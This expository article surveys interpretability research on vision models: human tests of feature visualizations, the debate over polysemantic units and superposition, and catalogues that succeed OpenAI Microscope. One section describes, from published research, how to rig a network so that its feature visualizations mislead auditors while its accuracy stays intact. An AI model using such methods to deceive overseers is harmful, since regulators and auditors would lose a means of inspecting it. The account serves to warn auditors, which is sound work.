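Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task through a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the nine strongest references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which contain almost no information about what it detects. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Participants could still use the weakly activating references to rule out an answer. If those all show corn, for example, the photograph with corn is probably wrong.

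This makes comparisons between models unreliable. The 2023 study gave ResNet-50 a score of 83% and ViT-B/32 a score of 80%, but ViT-B/32 does better when both are measured relative to these new baselines. The flaw doesn't explain why photographs beat synthetic images, because Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when they left out the weak references.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that people couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They tested features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers, using 13,400 responses from 377 participants. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs, and heatmaps showing which parts of the photographs mattered. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, while others described the feature in their own words.

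The score for a click depends on how the clicked pixel ranks in the new photograph's heatmap, on a scale where the heatmap's average value scores 50. Suppose the average is higher than 60% of the pixel values, and someone clicks on a pixel whose value is higher than 90% of them. The score is then 50 + 50 × (90 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 87.5. The researchers measured agreement between descriptions by using a language model to convert each one into a vector, then comparing the vectors.

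| Model | Training | Pointing score | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People can therefore learn from a page that combines several views, even for quite recent models. But their confidence is a poor guide to how much they have learned. They felt most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest pointing score and agreement. Features that responded to a small, definite area were generally easier to understand. The correlation between this property and the pointing score was 0.91, but only six models were compared.

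Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of InceptionV1 with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Automated scores would be much cheaper, but *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that the established scores for sparse autoencoders on vision models don't correlate with one another.

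### How to build a network with misleading pictures

Someone can also design a network so that a unit's feature visualization is completely wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) how to do this while leaving the network's answers almost unchanged.

Suppose InceptionV1's last layer has a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. The aim is to make a unit $A$ that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a donut.

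1. Train a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images made during feature visualization. This is easy, because the visualization process starts from noise and its images never look much like photographs. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time on new images.
2. Add a unit $B = \max(0,\, D - kE)$, where $k$ is a very large number. It copies the donut unit for synthetic images and is zero for photographs.
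3. Add a unit $C = \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E))$. It copies the feather unit for photographs and is zero for synthetic images.
4. Set $A = B + C$.

With $k = 100$ and some invented activations, this gives:

| Image | $E$ | $D$ | $F$ | $B$ | $C$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise at the start of visualization | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

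When a program visualizes $A$, it starts in the last row, where only the donut unit has any effect, so the gradient leads towards a donut at every step. The researchers used this method to give each class in the last layer of InceptionV1 the picture of another class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made the units' pictures show the Mona Lisa by replacing $D$ with a detector for it.

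A second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a filter that outputs zero unless its activation is unusually high. If photographs bring this filter to 10 at most, subtracting 10 keeps its output at zero for all of them, while a synthetic image that brings it to 40 would produce an output of 30. The filter partly copies the original unit, so optimizing the unit eventually activates the filter too, and the pattern that most activates the filter then dominates the picture. In one layer of ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

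Both methods are deliberate deception and require access to the network's weights. They matter most for audits, where a company might want to hide something from a regulator. Geirhos and colleagues didn't know whether this would become a realistic threat, but they concluded that an outside auditor shouldn't rely on feature visualizations. Dataset examples would expose the donut trick, because the strongest photographs for $A$ would still show feathers. But the researchers point out that others have found ways to manipulate dataset examples too.

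### What happens in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a milder version of this problem in an unaltered InceptionV1. They argued that if a synthetic picture of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does.

For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and the synthetic image of its class. They rescaled the results so that photographs of different classes scored 0 and photographs of the same class scored 1. For example, if the similarity was 0.2 for different classes, 0.5 for the same class and 0.26 for the synthetic image, the synthetic image would score (0.26 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.2.

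The synthetic images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to a real cat as a photograph of a pizza was. They scored higher only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion seems somewhat too broad. Synthetic images often repeat parts of an object and lack a normal background, which would make many units respond differently even if the right parts were present. The test also covered only pictures of whole classes, while most pages in a catalogue show units from earlier layers. But the test is still a good reason not to use the picture of a late unit to guess which earlier units are involved.

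Newer methods are designed to make synthetic images that the network processes more like real ones. *VITAL* (2025) compared one such method with older ones in a study of 58 people. Participants judged how well the pictures matched a word or a set of photographs that produced strong activations, and described pictures in their own words. They found the newer method's pictures considerably easier to understand. This is encouraging, but judging that a picture resembles some photographs is easier than predicting how a unit will respond to a new image.

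### What the theory proves

*Don't trust your eyes* also contains proofs about how much anyone can infer from an ideal feature visualization. The proofs assume that a user knows which image activates a unit most, which activates it least, and how strongly the unit responds to each. The user then has to predict the unit's response to another image.

A simple example shows the difficulty. Let $x_1$ measure how clearly an image shows dog eyes and $x_2$ how clearly it shows fur, both from 0 to 1, and consider two possible units:

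$$f = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad g = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

Two units, $f$ and $g$, can have identical feature visualizations but respond differently to other images. For example, both might respond most, with a value of 1, to an image with eyes and fur, and least, with a value of 0, to an image with neither. Their feature visualizations would then be identical, but for an image with eyes and no fur, $f$ could be 0.9 and $g$ 0.1.

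Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any rule for predicting a unit's responses from its two extreme images, there is a neural network that fits those images but for which the rule's prediction is off by at least half of the unit's range on some input. Always guessing the middle of the range would give no larger a maximum error. The user can't even be sure whether a response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum, and knowing that the network was trained doesn't help. The exceptions include units with a constant output and straight-line functions of a single number, neither of which is much like a unit in an image classifier.

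These worst-case results show that a picture can't guarantee a correct prediction, but they don't show how often real units behave like the worst case. In the experiments above, people often predicted better than chance. The proofs also don't cover a page that shows photographs from across a unit's whole range, since that gives the reader more information than the two extremes do.

### The limits of the strongest photographs

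Photographs did better than synthetic images in most of these experiments, but the usual selection of the top ten can also mislead. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which uses CLIP to label units automatically, compared its labels with random samples of strongly activating images. For the most interpretable units of two networks, the labels fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed something only slightly related. Labels for simple properties, such as colours, fitted these wider samples better than labels for objects did.

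This drift doesn't always mean that the label is wrong. Suppose 60 photographs in a collection of 50,000 show violins. The top 1% contains 500 photographs, so even a perfect violin detector would have mostly other things there. To judge the label, a reader also needs to know how strongly the unit responds to those other things. Researchers checked this for a curve detector and for CLIP's Donald Trump unit, but ordinary catalogue pages don't give this information.

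Images that produce moderate responses can also reveal errors that the top images don't show. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) begins with a model that has learned a known bias. The images that produce the strongest responses don't show the bias, but some that produce moderate responses do. The researchers used such images to find groups of examples that don't fit the bias, then trained the model further on those groups and improved its performance on them.

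Showing only the images that activate a unit most strongly is a design choice in a catalogue. *Feature Visualization* (2017) notes that a dataset lets people see examples from the whole spectrum of activation, and describes this as a big advantage over synthetic images.

The choice of dataset matters as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for a feature in DINOv2 that responds to Brazilian scenes and symbols. They found one that fired on their Brazilian images, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps. Someone who had only the Brazilian images might have called it a Brazil feature. After seeing the lamps, Stevens and colleagues concluded that it doesn't reliably detect Brazilian symbols.

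### When the most active patch isn't the cause

Some catalogues also highlight the part of each photograph where a unit or feature was most active. In a convolutional network, the cause of the activation must lie within the limited area that feeds into that position. A vision transformer mixes information from all positions, so the cause may be anywhere in the image.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found examples of this in a CLIP model. One feature, which they called "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background of a photograph. When they used attribution to trace the activation back to the image, the important region contained spilled pills. They report that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

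Insertion tests check how well attribution identifies the parts of a photograph that activate a feature. A program starts with a blank image and adds patches of the photograph, beginning with those ranked most important. After each addition, it measures how much of the feature's original activation has returned. If the full photograph gives an activation of 10, a good ranking might recover 8 with the first quarter of the patches, while a bad one might recover only 2. Patches chosen by attribution restored the activation considerably faster than patches chosen by how active the feature was there. Attribution did modestly better even for features whose active patch was in the expected place. However, a few patches on a blank background are an unnatural image, so the test may not fully reflect how the feature behaves in ordinary photographs.

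Han and colleagues write that the two kinds of map frequently differ, but clear mismatches were a minority. They inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and found few mismatches before layer 9. The share was highest in layer 22, at about 14%, where the mismatches tended to affect abstract features such as "three" or "knight in armour". The highlighted patch is therefore a reasonable place to start for most features, but it is less reliable for abstract features in late layers.

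### From a picture to a test

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always combining them with other methods. Defenders of feature visualization describe good practice in similar terms. *Feature Visualization* treats a synthetic image as a hypothesis to check against photographs, as with the dog-fur unit 4a:143. Later work on curve detectors checked its interpretations much more extensively.

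Stevens and colleagues describe a way to test such an idea by changing the network's activations. They change one feature in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation vector, add back the part of the vector the autoencoder failed to reproduce, and run the rest of the model on the result. Adding that part back ensures that any change in the output comes from the edited feature and not from reconstruction errors.

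If the pictures suggest that a feature detects a certain marking on birds, suppressing that feature should change the predicted species in a specific way, and researchers found that it did. In a model that labels every part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" while leaving the other labels in place.

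## Were single units the right thing to catalogue?

Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds strongly to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It became the standard example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several things that people see as unrelated. If many units are like this, a catalogue with one page per unit may have the wrong entries, even if its pictures are good. Many researchers concluded this after 2020. In October 2026, one of the people who had made the example famous argued that he and his colleagues had misread the unit.

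### The reading of 2020

*Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and others, considers and rejects the idea that 4e:55 might detect something cats and cars have in common. The synthetic images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and the researchers saw no shared feature in them. Later introductions repeated this account. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the description of the unit for general readers, and AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* says that it "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

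Polysemantic units make circuits hard to trace. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the connection between them could represent 25 different relationships, and nobody can tell them apart.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to explain where such units come from. Unit 4c:447 is a fairly pure car detector. Olah and Cammarata expected to find another car detector in the next block, 4d, but 4c:447 instead had strong positive connections to a number of units that mainly seemed to detect dogs. The network had apparently mixed the car signal into the dog units, which Olah and colleagues called superposition. They suggested that this saves units. Cars and dogs rarely appear at the same place in a photograph, so the dog units could carry both signals, and a later layer could separate them again.

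### Three features in two units

Superposition is possible because a layer has many more directions than units. Suppose a layer has only two units but has to record three features, which are cats, violins and cars. Each feature gets a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations: (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for a violin and (0.7, 0.7) for a car. A unit in the next layer can then look for the feature with direction $d$ by computing

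$$r = \max(0,\; d \cdot x - 0.7)$$

where $x$ is the current activation vector. This gives:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat readout | Violin readout | Car readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Violin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Cat and violin | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When an image shows a single thing, only the correct readout is positive. But a cat next to a violin produces a false car signal stronger than the signal from a real car. The arrangement therefore works only for features that rarely occur together.

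With more units, the overlap can be much smaller. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, compared with 0.7 for cats and cars in this example. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of units. The interference still adds up, so only a small share of the features can be active at once.

A catalogue of this small layer would show cats and cars on the page for unit 1, and violins and cars on the page for unit 2. Both pages would be accurate, but neither would be for cars alone, even though the next layer can detect cars. CLIP may be a real example, since it can recognize San Francisco without an obvious San Francisco unit.

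*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls polysemantic units a "logical consequence" of superposition. But a unit can also look polysemantic without superposition. It might detect a shape that two different objects share, like the detector that responds to both a baseball's stitching and a shark's teeth. Or it might detect something real that the observer has no concept for. In a comment on the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction becomes more active both when a system warms up and when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic.

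A page with mixed pictures is therefore weak evidence of superposition. Better evidence would be a later unit that reads out the combination, as the car readout does in the table.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

If a layer does store features in superposition, the catalogue needs an entry for each direction, and a program has to find those directions first. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton used sparse autoencoders to look for them in the network's first five layers. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as

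$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where the $d_i$ are learned directions, $f_i(x)$ is how active direction $i$ is, and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero.

In the example above, the program could describe the activations (0.7, 0.7) as 0.7 of a cat plus 0.7 of a violin, for a sum of 1.4, or as one car, for a sum of 1. The penalty makes the program choose the car, which is correct. But it would also choose the car for a photograph that really shows a cat and a violin. The activations would then be (1, 1), which the program could describe as one cat plus one violin, for a sum of 2, or as about 1.4 cars, for a sum of about 1.4. The method therefore relies on the simplest description usually being the true one.

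Gorton gave the autoencoder twice as many directions as units in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in blocks 3a and 3b. To save computing time, she trained on only one branch of each block. For 3b, this was the branch with 5 by 5 patches, so its 96 units got 768 directions. She took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so she chose them in proportion to how strongly they activated the layer. She trained on a total of 5 billion vectors, counting repeats.

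Some of the resulting directions closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations the known detectors miss. Gorton confirmed this with drawn curves of many orientations and radii. This shows that the layer contains information about the missing orientations, but it doesn't prove that the network stores these curves as separate features. Curve detectors respond over a range of orientations, so adding two neighbouring ones could also give a direction that responds most strongly to an orientation between theirs.

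The autoencoder also split some mixed units:

- Olah's group had been unable to categorize unit 44 of the second layer, conv2d1. It came apart into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and more complex edge-like patterns.
- Unit 3b:376 detects boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. It split into a general boundary detector and one for fur, both with the same orientation.
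- Unit 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split into a detector for each curve and a third that still responded to both.

Gorton suspected that the third detector was a failure of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. The double-curve direction became weaker and the two single-curve directions became stronger. This fits her suspicion, but it also means the result depends on a setting the researcher chose. To find out whether the network itself treats the two curves separately, one would have to check whether units in the next block use them separately.

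Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and presents examples rather than a systematic comparison. She had assumed that each feature would stay within a single branch, but then she trained an autoencoder on all of 3b. Even the most concentrated features, which included curve detectors, had only about 80% of their weight in the 5 by 5 branch, and many others seemed to be spread across branches. Her original autoencoders therefore missed some features, although this doesn't invalidate the ones they found.

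### Cammarata changes his mind

Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an AI startup that does interpretability research. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that people can study its units directly. He calls the essay informal and its claim a working hypothesis.

His criticism is more credible because it is directed at his own earlier work, but his employer also has an interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

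He now thinks 4e:55 detects a V shape. The Chinese technology site Leiphone describes the evidence in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). Cammarata's team changed the constraints on feature visualization so the optimization stayed closer to the way real photographs activate the unit. They also looked at what pushes the unit's summed input furthest below zero. The pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat all activated the unit. Round faces, balls and wheels had the opposite effect.

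On this account, the whiskers and fur in the old pictures were a side effect of the optimization. ImageNet has so many photographs of cats and dogs that maximizing activation tends to add parts of these animals to the picture.

This is plausible, and the 2017 appendix to *Feature Visualization* hinted at it by noting that when units in 4e react to several concepts, these are "usually still visually similar". However, people are good at finding a common shape when they look for one, and a full explanation also has to cover the cat legs. Drawings would be a better test, as they were for curve detectors. If the unit detects V shapes, it should respond to a V without fur or metal, its response should change smoothly as the angle opens, and a cat's face turned so its outline is round should activate it much less.

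### Does anything read the car code?

Cammarata's argument about the car circuit matters more for superposition, because that circuit was the original evidence for it. He writes that it was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another. His main objection is that "nothing reads that combination", which in terms of the small example means that the car signal reaches the dog units but no later unit computes the car readout.

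According to Leiphone, his team traced gradients through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. They concluded that the supposed dog units detect left-right symmetric objects facing the camera directly, which can be dogs or cars. The signal then continues to separate later units for cars and dogs.

Later car units do use the signal, but the two claims are compatible if those units use it only as one ingredient, much as a car detector uses a wheel detector that also fires for bicycles. A unit that detects frontal views responds to a property of the image that is useful for recognizing many things, not to cars specifically.

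On this account, it isn't obvious why the car detector 4c:447 should feed detectors for frontal views. The unit responds to windows above wheels, a pattern at least as clearly visible from the side of a car as from the front.

### Did the architecture spoil the last layers?

The units of 5b, InceptionV1's last block, were the hardest to name. Leiphone reports that researchers at the time thought people could understand only about 5% of them. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture that made the later layers "overflow", and weak visualization tools that made those layers look even worse. He kept the model's size and training data the same, but trained versions with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the units in the last layer of these versions are "easily interpretable".

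Leiphone's example of a modern architecture with this result is ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022. One major difference from InceptionV1 is that ConvNeXt has shortcuts, usually called residual connections. If $F$ is what a block computes, the two designs are

$$x_{\text{next}} = F(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x + F(x)$$

In the first, used by InceptionV1, a block's output replaces its input. If 4d detects something that is used only in the final classification, the units of 4e, 5a and 5b all have to pass it on. In the second, the information can bypass them. This is probably at least part of what Cammarata means by overflow, but ConvNeXt also differs in other ways, such as the size of its patches and how it rescales activations. Adding the changes one at a time would show which matter.

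The 99–100% figure is a judgement of how easily people can interpret the units, based on improved pictures and both extremes of each unit's response. Cammarata's summary gives no threshold for "easily interpretable", and he warns against relying too much on any single score. Comparing the figure with the old one is not quite fair, because both the architecture and the tools have changed. Leiphone reports that the new tools alone make the original InceptionV1 much easier to read. To separate the two effects, someone would have to rate both networks with both sets of tools, preferably without knowing which network a unit came from.

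Zimmermann and colleagues found that none of the newer models they tested were easier to interpret than InceptionV1. They used older visualization tools and didn't concentrate on the last layer, so their result doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's. But it suggests that modern architecture alone doesn't make typical units more predictable.

### What happens when the network has less room

Superposition is supposed to result from a shortage of units, so Cammarata varied their number. He trained his improved network in sizes that differ by a factor of up to 300 and found it broadly readable at every size. The smaller networks used broader categories. For example, one unit might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate units for different kinds. He did not see the small networks combine unrelated categories.

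Leiphone describes a more extreme test on InceptionV1's block 3b. Cammarata reduced the block from 480 units to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten units were readable. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing ten separate curve detectors in the original network, and two responded to circular shapes.

This is good evidence that a shortage of units doesn't always lead to arbitrary mixtures, but it may not rule out superposition elsewhere. Edges, curves and textures occur in nearly every photograph, often close together, and the small example shows why superposition works badly for features that occur together. Sombreros and fireboats are rare, so a network would gain more from overlapping them. A late block would therefore be a harder test of Cammarata's view.

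The success of the improved architecture may also have another explanation. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that language models probably use something like superposition in the shared stream of information that runs past the blocks, rather than in the units inside them. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that the stream has a greater need for compression.

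Linsefors is writing about transformers, but a similar argument might apply here. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so its units have to both compute and carry information forward. Adding shortcuts could move the overlapping features out of the units and into such a stream. The units would then look clean even if superposition had been the right explanation for the original network. Looking for overlapping features in the improved network's residual stream would help test this.

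### Units that grow like branches

Cammarata doesn't claim that every unit responds to only one thing. He explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a unit starts with one subject during training, then extends to neighbouring subjects, and from those to others. In a language model, a unit that first detected the letters "iy" extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone gives a visual example, in which a unit that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

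He traces the idea to the 2021 article on CLIP, which described units that responded to oddly linked things, such as Philadelphia and the Philippines. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, and the late layers were still messy. He followed the least readable units he could find, and they too seemed to expand to reasonable, related subjects.

If this is right, the unit's page in a catalogue would still show flowers next to broccoli. But instead of replacing the units with learned directions, the catalogue could show pictures from several stages of training, so that readers could see how the subjects are connected.

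This explanation can fit almost anything, because enough intermediate steps can connect any two subjects. A simple control would be to show people triggers from two unrelated units, tell them that the triggers belong to a single unit, and see how often they find a convincing path between them. A better test would be to look at a unit halfway through training and predict what it will respond to next.

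Cammarata also criticizes the main alternative, the directions learned by sparse autoencoders. According to Leiphone, he found that these directions respond several times more broadly than the original units, and he suspects that at least some of them are artifacts of the method. Gorton found the opposite in her examples, where the directions were more specific than the units. But her examples are not a random sample, and how broad a response appears depends on whether weak activations are counted. Both sides could settle this point by measuring randomly chosen units and directions from the same layer in the same way.

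### What the critics object to

MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and reported three critical responses, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. Most of them are about what the essay means for language models rather than whether unit 4e:55 detects a V.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. He had already criticized sparse autoencoders too, in *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on a rap verse about interpretability research. He wrote there that training them is more art than science and that they do worse than simple baselines on a standard test. So one can doubt that learned directions are the right entries for a catalogue without accepting that units are.

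Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. This figure depends heavily on what counts as understanding, but it can be true even if most units have a sensible label. Labels for 4b:373 and 4c:447 don't explain how the network combines wheels with windows, let alone how millions of such connections produce an answer.

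Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues had explained that their team was turning away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. They wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress by experiment. By that standard, readable units are valuable only if they have a practical use, such as finding an error that other methods miss.

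Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of units matter. This is a substantial concession about what to catalogue. Activation atlases exist because units rarely act alone, which would be true even if every unit's page were perfectly clear.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay from Goodfire, reports that the units of language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. The evidence for sparsity came from a single model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many units each of 23 models needs per word or word fragment to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about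 twentyfold. A reader would therefore have to look up more units to explain one prediction in the largest model.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes each unit in a language model fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

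### Which experiments would decide

The dispute about the car circuit is the easiest to settle, because the two explanations make different predictions about the original network. The "car pattern" here means the pattern of activations that 4c:447 produces in the dog units of 4d.

| Test | If the dog units store a car code | If they detect frontal, symmetrical views |
|---|---|---|
| Show a car from the side | The car pattern appears | The pattern is weak or absent |
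| Show an owl or a mask facing the camera | The pattern is weak or absent | The units respond strongly |
| Remove the pattern from 4d | Car logits fall whenever the pattern was present | Logits for many classes fall, mainly for frontal views |

For the third test, let $v$ be the car pattern, scaled to length 1. The program replaces each activation vector $x$ with $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$ and runs the rest of the network. It should also remove random patterns of the same strength for comparison, because almost any damage to 4d could lower the car logits. If removing the car pattern does no more harm than removing a random one, Cammarata is right that nothing in the rest of the network uses it. If removing it specifically harms the recognition of cars from every side, the explanation from 2020 could still be right.

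Cammarata's team has already cut connections in this circuit, so the most useful next step would be for an independent group to write down its predictions and repeat the work. The group would have to use exactly the same network, because Gorton found that a popular copy of InceptionV1 had small errors in one type of layer that significantly changed how the model behaved.

Even a clear answer about this circuit wouldn't show whether units or learned directions make the better catalogue. To compare them, researchers could choose units and autoencoder directions at random from the same layers, make the same kind of page for each, and ask people to predict responses to new photographs. The photographs should cover the whole range of activation, since people predict moderate responses much less accurately than extreme ones. Pages for random directions in the same layers' activation space would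 provide a baseline.

This test would be most informative in the late blocks of the original InceptionV1 and of Cammarata's improved version. If superposition spoiled the original's units, learned directions should do much better than units there. If Cammarata is right, pages made with his new tools for the original's units should do about as well as pages for its directions. Nearly all of the last-layer units in the improved version should also be predictable to people who have never seen them.

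## What became of Microscope, and what can be browsed now?

OpenAI has retired Microscope, but there is no known public record of when or why. The launch post is still online and has no closure notice. It is unclear whether OpenAI kept the images or whether anyone else saved the whole collection.

According to Synced, OpenAI expected the site to be most valuable for comparing models over the long term. The launch post said more models and techniques would follow and encouraged readers to reuse the images, but it didn't promise to keep the site running. The open licence let anyone copy the collection, although few users would have had a reason to copy millions of images. Some partial copies probably exist, since the students who studied CLIP's last layer downloaded that layer's feature visualizations.

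### What happens to an article when its links die

The damage depends on what the article contains besides the link. *CLIP enrichment circuits* has diagrams whose units used to open in Microscope, and readers can still see the diagrams but can no longer click through to the pictures. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes from Bau Lab, still refers students to the Microscope website for several networks. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* loses less because it names the layer and unit, reproduces Microscope's image, and shows a home-made version for comparison.

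People can still test a claim with a complete address, such as "4c:447 is a car detector", because InceptionV1 is public. The 2017 appendix also shows synthetic images for all nine blocks. But new pictures aren't the ones the original writer saw, because synthetic images vary with the settings and photographs vary with the sample. If a new page doesn't fit an old claim, the reader can't tell whether the claim was wrong or the pictures changed.

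A new catalogue also has to use the same unit numbers as Microscope. Akanksha Devkar's InceptionV1 browser has 5,804 units, four fewer than the design in the original GoogLeNet paper. Microscope's copy of the network also had 5,804, because its block 4a has 508 units instead of 512. The matching total suggests that the unit numbers also match, and a reader can check by opening a few well-known units, such as 4c:447.

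### Catalogues that are open now

None of the current catalogues covers as many models as Microscope did, and several were each made by one person. Devkar's browser is on Hugging Face. Youngjin Shin made an InceptionV1 playground, which is also called *Feature Visualization*. Two catalogues cover RN50x4, the CLIP model that was in Microscope: the *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* and a browser that accompanies Bocini's master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (2025).

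Stevens and colleagues, at Ohio State University, have published dashboards for directions that sparse autoencoders found in two vision transformers. The Serre Lab's *LENS Project* has a page for each class that ResNet-50 can recognize. Cammarata trained an improved InceptionV1 to support his argument about superposition, and has put the model online.

| Catalogue | Model | What it indexes | Coverage | Host |
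|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devkar's browser | InceptionV1 | units | 5,804 units, ten photographs each | Hugging Face |
| Shin's playground | InceptionV1 | units and other targets | over 1,500 units | GitHub Pages |
| *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* | CLIP RN50x4 | units | 2,560 units, up to 100 photographs each | Hugging Face |
| Bocini's browser | CLIP RN50x4 | units | 2,560 units | Streamlit |
| Stevens and colleagues' dashboards | CLIP and DINOv2 | learned directions | 24,576 directions per autoencoder | GitHub Pages |
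| LENS | ResNet-50 | classes | ten concepts for each of 1,000 classes | Hugging Face |
| Cammarata's network | improved InceptionV1 | units | no count given | Goodfire |

Devkar's browser is the closest replacement for Microscope's InceptionV1 pages. It has synthetic images and dataset examples, but no DeepDream images or tuning curves. The data are also available outside the website, in about 63,800 rows, which is consistent with one synthetic image and ten photographs for each of the 5,804 units.

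Shin's playground covers only about a quarter of the network's units, but it offers more kinds of target. For example, a reader can visualize either a class's logit or its probability. The two can give different pictures because softmax makes a class's probability depend on the other classes' logits too. If two classes both have a logit of 5, each has a probability of 50%. Raising the first logit to 7 increases the first class's probability to 88%, but so does lowering the second to 3. A picture optimized for probability may therefore show things that count against other classes instead of what the chosen class looks like.

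Cammarata's network is useful for judging his claim that nearly all of its last-layer units are easy to interpret. It won't help anyone check an old claim about 4c:447, because its unit numbers don't match the original's.

### Rebuilding the CLIP pages

The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* is a collection of files for a web application. Each photograph's file name contains its rank, the unit's activation, and its ImageNet number. In the example on the dataset's page, the activation is 0.8234 at rank 0 and 0.7891 at rank 1. Readers can use these values to see how quickly a unit's response falls over its top 100 photographs, which an ordinary page of ten pictures doesn't show. These are still extreme responses, since 100 photographs are less than 0.01% of ImageNet's training and validation images.

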